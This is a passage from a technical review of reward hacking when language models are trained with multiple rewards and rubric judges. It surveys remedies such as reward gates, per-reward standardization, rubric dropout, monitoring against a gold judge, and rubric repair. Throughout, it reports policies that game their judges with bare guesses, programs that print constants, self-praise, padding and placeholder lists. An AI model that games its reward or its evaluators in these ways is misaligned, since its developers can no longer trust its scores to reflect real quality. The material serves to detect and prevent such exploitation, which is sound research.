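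The pattern was similar in programming, where the secondary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The smaller policy's pass@4 was 0.325 when trained on correctness alone and 0.096 when trained on the sum of the two rewards. In one example, the policy trained on the sum wrote a program that printed a constant without reading the input. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.355, and the policy's programs ran slightly faster than those of the policy trained only on correctness.

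The mathematics test probably exaggerates the problems with summing rewards. Responses were limited to 512 tokens and the starting model averaged 497, so it must often have hit the limit, which made trying to solve the problem less likely to be rewarded. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on a single attempt was 0.708 when only correctness was rewarded, 0.663 with the gate and 0.579 with the sum.

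The gate also lowered accuracy more on two other models, both Llamas, when Li and colleagues rewarded brevity, from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627. On the larger Llama, the plain sum and the minimum did not collapse, and accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62. The gate's main advantage is that it did not collapse in any test, including one with three rewards at once.

### Choosing which reward comes first

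Developers usually know which reward matters most. When they don't, Li and colleagues propose training a trial policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and measuring each policy's KL distance per token from the starting model. The reward that moves its policy least goes first. They reason that a shortcut is usually something the starting model almost never writes, so a policy that adopts one has moved far from that model.

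On Qwen3-4B, training for brevity moved the policy a distance of 4.18 per token, and training for correctness moved it 1.01. The method picked correctness in every setting. The distances have to be measured on text written by the trained policy. The starting model's text contains hardly any bare guesses, so measuring on it gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have put brevity first.

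A reward may move the policy only a small distance because the behaviour it rewards was already common. The policies in Wang's arithmetic experiments exploited their judges mainly with fluent wrong solutions, which they also wrote before training. A judge with that weakness might move a policy very little, so the method might put it first. Li and colleagues accept that a small move doesn't guarantee a good reward. Their tests favoured the method because the secondary rewards were simple rules with blatant shortcuts.

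### Rewards on different scales

A reward can also dominate a sum because its scores vary more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage is its standard deviation divided by the total's. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

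A small Llama model trained to translate English into readable Japanese showed this effect. One reward scored accuracy and the other scored readability, and the readability scores varied more. The policy first avoided difficult Japanese words and then stopped writing Japanese. In one example it replied with a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained policy's translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

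MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, so both rewards in the example above would have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With this change, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained policy 68.8% of the time. In translation into Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced 68.7% of its outputs in the wrong language, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Repairing the reward worked nearly as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language, the share for ordinary GRPO fell to 1.2%, and its win rate was 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

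Rescaling can't help when the rewards already have the same scale and one is easier to earn. In the brevity test by Li and colleagues, training with MO-GRPO also ended in nine-token guesses, with a pass@4 of 0.217. In the test with negative answers, pass@4 fell to 0.021, slightly lower than under the plain sum. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, and in their small model its outcome depends on how compatible the rewards are and sometimes on the starting policy. Giving rewards equal influence is also the wrong goal if correctness matters more than brevity. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can cause problems when rewards differ in importance or reliability.

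*GDPO* (2026) uses a similar method that also standardizes the combined advantages over the whole batch. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics test, GDPO with fixed equal weights averaged 52.5% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for ordinary GRPO. The model had scored 55.9% before training, so GDPO still reduced its accuracy.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' own remedy recalculates the weights as training proceeds. A reward gets more weight if its average is below that of the other rewards, if its scores are unstable, or if it has stopped improving. The method multiplies the three signals together, then scales the weights so that they average 1. The signal for lagging rewards is

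log(1 + exp(5 × (average of all rewards − this reward's average))).

Suppose correctness averages 0.3 while format and length each average 0.9. Correctness then gets a weight of about 2.3, and format and length get about 0.34 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.68 instead of 2. A correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.3 instead of 1.

| Qwen3-4B on three mathematics tests | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
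|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

A developer who chose between these policies by average score would pick the one that had become much worse at mathematics. An evaluation that adds up the same rewards as training can therefore hide this failure.

Fixing the weight of correctness at twice that of each other reward raised accuracy to 45.9%, still below the untrained model. Keeping that ratio as a preference but letting the weights adapt around it gave 60.2%. This adaptive method also raised a Llama model's average score for correctness and citations from 59.2 to 75.6 on answers that cite sources.

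This approach doesn't need a developer to name a primary reward, but it assumes that a lagging reward deserves more attention. A reward may lag because its judge wrongly rejects good answers, in which case the method would give the faulty judge more weight. Yuan and colleagues caution that the method does not validate the rewards themselves.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, to stop increasing each reward once it was no longer useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, with one reward for wording similar to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They used the average of several other measures of text quality as the gold reward. Training on either reward alone led to overoptimization, which began at what they call a proxy point.

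In one version of Moskovitz and colleagues' method, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward to its proxy point. Each reward has a weight that rises while the reward is below that point and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down, so the policy gains nothing by raising an easy reward past its proxy point. The researchers report that keeping rewards within their useful range improved the evaluation scores.

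The targets are hard to find. The best combination of the two rewards differed from the proxy points measured for each reward separately, so a developer can't set each target on its own. Moskovitz and colleagues found the targets by checking the gold reward repeatedly, either across several training runs or during a single one. That makes the method hard to use where trusted judgments are scarce.

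Li and colleagues tried a simplified version, which raised the weight on brevity until half the answers were short and then let it fall. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps of passing that target, leaving correctness as the only reward, yet Qwen3-4B still ended up giving nine-token guesses. Their version set a minimum for brevity but no maximum, and it didn't reward staying close to the starting model, so this isn't a fair test of the original. Still, the result suggests that correcting the weights after a shortcut has taken over may be too late. The likely reason, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that the policy by then produces too few good responses for training to reinforce.

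### What a gate leaves open

A gate needs some adjustment when the primary reward has degrees. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on reinforcement learning, describes a search agent for which a plain sum had failed. The repair multiplied the secondary rewards, for things like grounding and low cost, by

F1 × sigmoid(F1),

where F1 measures how well the answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. This keeps the secondary rewards from paying for wrong answers without requiring a strict pass mark.

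Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, describe two ways a gated reward can still mislead training. Among responses that pass the gate, one with a lower primary score can outrank one with a higher primary score by earning more of the secondary reward. And when every response in a group earns the full primary reward, only the secondary reward separates them, however small the difference. If eight answers are all correct and one is slightly too long, standardizing the rewards gives the long one a score of −2.47. In a group with four short correct answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer can therefore be penalized more for being slightly too long than a wrong answer in another group is for being wrong.

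Their method changes each gated reward's standardized scores only as much as needed to keep them from contradicting the ranking by the primary reward, and it gives equal scores to responses with full primary marks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. Compared with GDPO and an ordinary gate, the method raised the mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. Dropping the gated rewards helped mathematics about as much but lowered the writing score by 5.3 points.

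### Tasks with no reward to put first

Li and colleagues tested only tasks with an answer key or a set of program tests that could take priority over other rewards. They leave tasks with several primary rewards, or with none that deserves priority, to future work. Much open-ended writing and advice is like this, because a rubric score, a comparison judge and a length limit may each be useful without any being reliable enough to control the others.

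For writing tasks, Leng, Si and colleagues give a rubric judge's reward priority over the other rewards. The same judge produced the scores above, and the gains were smaller when a judge from another model family scored the writing. On one of their three models, the second judge scored their method's writing below that of five of the seven rival methods. They warn that their method makes the other rewards follow the rubric judge, including any biases it has.

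A gate can even increase the incentive to exploit a primary judge that can be fooled. If a short response fails the primary reward, a plain sum still gives it half the maximum for being short, so fooling the primary judge adds only the other half. Under the gate with λ = 1, the same response gets zero, so fooling the judge raises its reward from zero to the maximum.

Developers can avoid ranking the rewards by requiring a response to earn all of them. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a role-play reward that is the minimum of three yes-or-no checks, on format, length and variety, so a response that fails any check gets no reward. Like a rubric that requires every criterion, this rule can leave most responses with no reward. The three checks also don't measure whether the reply is good.

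The weights can also be changed without a primary reward, but the evidence that this helps on open-ended tasks is weak. When Yuan and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, their method raised the average score by only about half a point out of 100 compared with fixed weights. The same reward model produced the scores for both training and evaluation. The three scores also tended to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct.

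A gate that checks something narrower may be more practical. A developer who can't verify that advice is good may still be able to verify that its sources exist or that its code runs, and can withhold the other rewards when such a check fails. The policy could still exploit those rewards in any response that passes.

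## Detecting and repairing exploitation during training

A policy can still exploit its reward despite gates and better rubrics, so developers need to notice when exploitation starts and know what to change. They can't rely on the training reward for either, because it rises whether the policy is improving or cheating.

### Two judges marking the same responses

*Rubric Dropout* gives a good example of how to monitor for exploitation. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from a different benchmark, either 1,000 difficult medical conversations from HealthBench or a set of research questions, 368 of which never appeared in training. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses against the same criteria. Claude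 costs about 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it for these checks but not for training.

With the largest policy on medical prompts, the gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the gold score fell by about 22 points between its peak and step 600.

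The training judge's and gold judge's scores can be far apart without any exploitation. Suppose the true quality at step t is q(t), the training judge always scores 30 points too high, and the gold judge always scores 5 points too low. The scores are then q(t) + 30 and q(t) − 5, which rise and fall together and always differ by 35 points. If the training judge instead wrongly passes a constant share L of unmet criteria, and q is the share of criteria actually met, its score is q + L(1 − q), which still rises only when q does. For one judge's score to rise while the other's falls, at least one judge's errors must change as the policy changes.

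Those changing errors could be the gold judge's, for example if it marked down a layout that the policy used more and more. The researchers therefore also looked at the responses. Late in training, they found repeated headings and lists of placeholders, and every science response ran to the length limit. This evidence makes exploitation a better explanation than mistakes by the gold judge.

### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

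A fixed rubric makes shortcuts easy to learn. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized", it earns credit on every prompt with that criterion, at every step. The paper is named after its remedy, which removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge marks all the criteria in one call, so this requires no extra judge calls.

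Dropout leaves the same criteria for every response to a prompt, so identical responses always get identical rewards. If it chose criteria separately for each response, two identical responses that meet criteria 1 and 2 but fail 3 and 4 could get different rewards. A response scored on criteria 1 and 2 would get a reward of 1, while its duplicate scored on 3 and 4 would get 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second.

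Dropout also makes the reward less steady for a response whose lead rests on one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by four criteria of weight 1 each. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, both leads average 2, but the first is always either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training should therefore favour improvement across many criteria over a large gain on one. The researchers present this as intuition, not an established explanation.

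The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The overclaim fraction covers criteria that only the training judge accepts.

| Prompts | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Overclaim fraction | Reward on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medical | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
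| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout's largest gain was 7 points, on science prompts, where it slowed the decline but did not stop it. From its peak to step 600, the science score fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Both dropout runs finished near 53%. Training on the full rubric and stopping at the peak, near step 200, would have produced a policy scoring 67.5%. Stopping then would have helped more than dropout in this experiment, but identifying the peak requires a gold judge.

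The medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers ran 50% dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. No medical gain exceeded 3 points at any model size, which is about the difference between those two runs. With the largest policy, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse on medical prompts than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer.

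Many rubrics repeat one requirement across several criteria. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each independently half the time removes the requirement in only one step out of eight, whereas dropping them as a group removes it in half of the steps. Grouping similar criteria raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, though the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs. Neither method should help much against a remark that persuades the judge to pass everything, because the remark earns credit whichever criteria remain.

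### How soon a policy finds a planted flaw

An ordinary judge has many flaws, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted known flaws. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. The bonus rewarded certain words, a friendly closing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each bonus on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions.

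They counted exploitation as starting at the first step by which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
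| General instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

In the other two settings, exploitation never started. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

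The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses had the feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. In both datasets, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. This is probably because training on the legitimate part of the reward makes the policy produce more of whatever good answers tend to contain, including irrelevant features, so it soon produces those features often enough to learn that they are rewarded. Three runs per dataset is little evidence, and the ratio doesn't account for how common a feature was to begin with, which mattered a great deal in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

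Once exploitation had started, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded a fixed layout. The policy could produce that layout on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the layout spread. So a flaw is less urgent if it is hard for the policy to exploit, but exploitation of an easy one can become widespread between infrequent checks.

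Both self-praise runs began exploiting the flaw after step 400, so a developer who declared them safe at that point would have been wrong. On health questions, the policy trained with this flaw scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for the same training without a planted flaw. A general benchmark could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise from general instructions scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a flaw.

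### Dating the onset from training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from each step, but not the bonus as a separate value. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at several checkpoints, and then searches more closely where the frequency rises.

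The better of two versions detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the fixed-layout run, where exploitation emerged so gradually that the onset could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 checkpoints missed three runs, and showing it the scores did not help.

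The specialized agent cost about five cents per run, so it is worth trying, but all six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a run without any. It also analysed the logs after training had finished, when it could compare earlier responses with later ones. It sometimes placed the exploitation at about the right step but misidentified the cause. In the run that rewarded friendly closings, it was off by only seven steps but described the exploit as padding with comments about the answer.

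### What to log and when to stop

The following routine combines these methods with the checks from earlier sections:

1. Before training, set aside prompts that differ from the training prompts, and choose a gold judge from another model family. Score the starting policy with both judges.
2. Every 20 steps or so, save the policy and have it answer those prompts. Log both judges' scores, the overclaim fraction, response length, the share of refusals and the KL distance.
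3. Log the reward on the training prompts under the full rubric, so that a remedy that merely slows learning doesn't look like protection.
4. Read some of the highest-scoring responses next to answers to the same prompts from an early checkpoint.
5. Every few checks, ask a judge that can't see the rubric whether it prefers the current policy to an earlier one.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) chose a new checkpoint whenever the reward had risen by at least 0.05, rather than at regular intervals. This adds checks while the policy is changing quickly. But a reward near its ceiling can stay flat while quality falls, so developers should also keep checking at regular intervals.

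Some runs need earlier checks than others. *SimHack* (2026) uses a simulator and data from 325 coding runs to predict when exploitation will begin, without running the training. *SimHack* found that sampling more responses per prompt made exploitation start earlier, and that ordering prompts from easy to hard made it worse.

A run should stop when the gold score has been clearly below its best value for two or three checks in a row while the proxy score has held steady or risen. Developers can detect smaller falls if they use more prompts. If the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 25 points and the errors at two checkpoints are independent, the difference between the checkpoints' average scores has a standard error of 1.1 points with 1,000 prompts and 2.0 points with 300. When the largest policy was trained on the full rubric, its medical score fell by about 3 points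 from its peak. Developers would probably detect a fall of that size with 1,000 prompts but might miss it with 300.

If the overclaim fraction grows while the gold score holds steady, developers should check more often and read the disputed criteria. Exploitation rates serve as a similar warning sign, and developers can track the self-internalization gap between gold checks because measuring it doesn't require a judge.

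Some direct evidence supports stopping training when there are signs of reward hacking. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers did this with a Llama 2 policy, using an automatic signal to decide when to stop. The resulting policy was considerably better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty.

### What to repair first

After stopping training, developers should return to a checkpoint from before the decline, because repairing the reward may not correct a policy that has fully adopted a shortcut. The pattern in the logs can then help them find the problem.

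| What the checks show | Likely fault | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gold judge rejects credit that the training judge gives | Judge errors | Split compound criteria, require evidence or use a stronger judge |
| Both judges agree that responses meet more criteria, but a judge without the rubric prefers an earlier policy | The rubric leaves something out | Add the missing quality, or charge for padding |
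| Each reward is accurate, but easy ones rise while the important one falls | The rule for adding rewards | Gate the easy rewards |
| Every judge approves, but human readers object | An error that the judges share | Give a judge references, sources or test results |

It makes sense to repair the judge first, because nobody can tell what a rubric is missing while the judge is misapplying it. Repairing the judge won't be enough if the rubric is also at fault, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they switched to a stronger judge.

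A deletion test is a quick way to find judge errors. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 training responses that a judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited that criterion in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the edit, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave full credit when the policy only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

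In Fan and Yoon's repair, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further where possible, by having a program rather than a model check a criterion and by showing the judge only the context it needs.

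### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before the policy finds them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model attack each rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. One such answer named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, an error the rubric didn't check for. A separate judge, which isn't given the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the method keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no change.

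The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers in nine datasets. Average accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the prompts and 77.1% after repair. The best competing method, the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. Most of the gain from repair depended on the attacker writing answers that tried to cheat. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to cheat. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

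They then trained three small policies on the rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a narrow margin. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the length-controlled win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best rival.

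This is good evidence that the repaired rubrics are better, but only indirect evidence that they resist exploitation, because the study doesn't track proxy and gold scores through training. The attacker may also find different exploits from the ones the policy finds. And if the judge that confirms the faults is wrong, its error goes into the rubric.

### Changing the rubric as the policy changes

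Updating the rubric during training lets developers respond to what the policy does. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If a judge finds that the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that reduces the reward to zero when violated. If the judge finds no exploitation, it turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion. For instance, when a user asked for a sports broadcast "script", the policy wrote Python code, which met a criterion that required only a script. The new criterion specified a broadcast script.

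In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained for 300 steps, and its win rate was the share of its answers that beat GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100. Adding two general criteria against cheating delayed the decline until about step 220. When the rubric was updated at every step, the win rate kept rising, from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in all three repeated runs. The same GPT-4.1 answers had guided the updates, so a comparison with another model is more independent. Against Qwen3-8B, the win rate rose from 30% to 69% over the same period. These results don't show whether the improvement would last beyond 300 steps.

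The judge needed a reference answer to detect exploitation reliably. Two frontier models both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions when it had a reference and 65.3% when it didn't. Repairing exploits without a reference produced a worse policy than training with the fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps partly because some responses wrongly received zero reward. Averaging the new criteria with the others also worked less well than giving them a veto.

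Changing the rubric during training makes the reward harder to interpret. In this experiment, the reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, when prompts recurred under stricter criteria. Developers who update a rubric therefore need a gold judge and test rubrics that stay fixed.

Fan and Yoon change the rubric less often, between stages of training. They accept new wording only if it brings the judge's verdicts on held-out responses closer to a panel's and preserves the original requirement. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. With these changes and their evidence checks, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 78.4% of a set of medical research questions, compared with 72.4% under ordinary GRPO. The best alternative, another training algorithm that left the rubric unchanged, was close behind at 76.6%.

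Fan and Yoon's results suggest that criteria written for a late policy's mistakes are less useful to an early one. When they trained a new policy on the final rubric from the start, it gained only 5.0% of the full method's improvement on one benchmark and 20.7% on another. On both, it scored below ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. Each figure comes from one run.

Repairs that work at first can also fail later in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that repaired rewards generally worked for new policies trained from scratch, but performance in a simulated glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair process had. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a record of earlier exploits and penalizes them more heavily if they return.

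### Cost and coverage of the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | Error it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the gold peak | Gold scores at every check | Any decline that the gold judge can detect | The flaw itself, and errors that both judges share |
| Rubric dropout | Almost none | Habits that satisfy the same criterion everywhere | Missing criteria, and tricks that work on all criteria |
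| A gate on secondary rewards | Almost none | Easy rewards that crowd out an important one | Errors in the reward that controls the gate |
| Rubric repair before training | Several rounds of model calls per prompt, once | Missing or vague criteria | Judge errors, and exploits that the attacker doesn't think of |
| Evidence checks | Two more scores per criterion | Credit for content that isn't there | Qualities that the rubric doesn't mention |
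| Rubric updates at every step | 41% more time per step in CARE, plus a reference answer per prompt | New exploits as they appear | Exploits that the updating judge misses |
| A stronger training judge | A higher price for every response | Most kinds of false credit | What the rubric leaves out |

None of these studies compares dropout, repair before training and continual updates on the same policy, so we can't rank the methods by the size of their reported gains. Overhead and timing are a better basis for choosing between them. Dropout adds so little overhead that developers can use it from the start, and repair before training suits rubrics that a developer will reuse across many runs. Continual updates are best suited to long runs on prompts with reliable reference answers. A developer without such references may do better to stop at the gold peak, correct the rubric by hand and resume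 from there.
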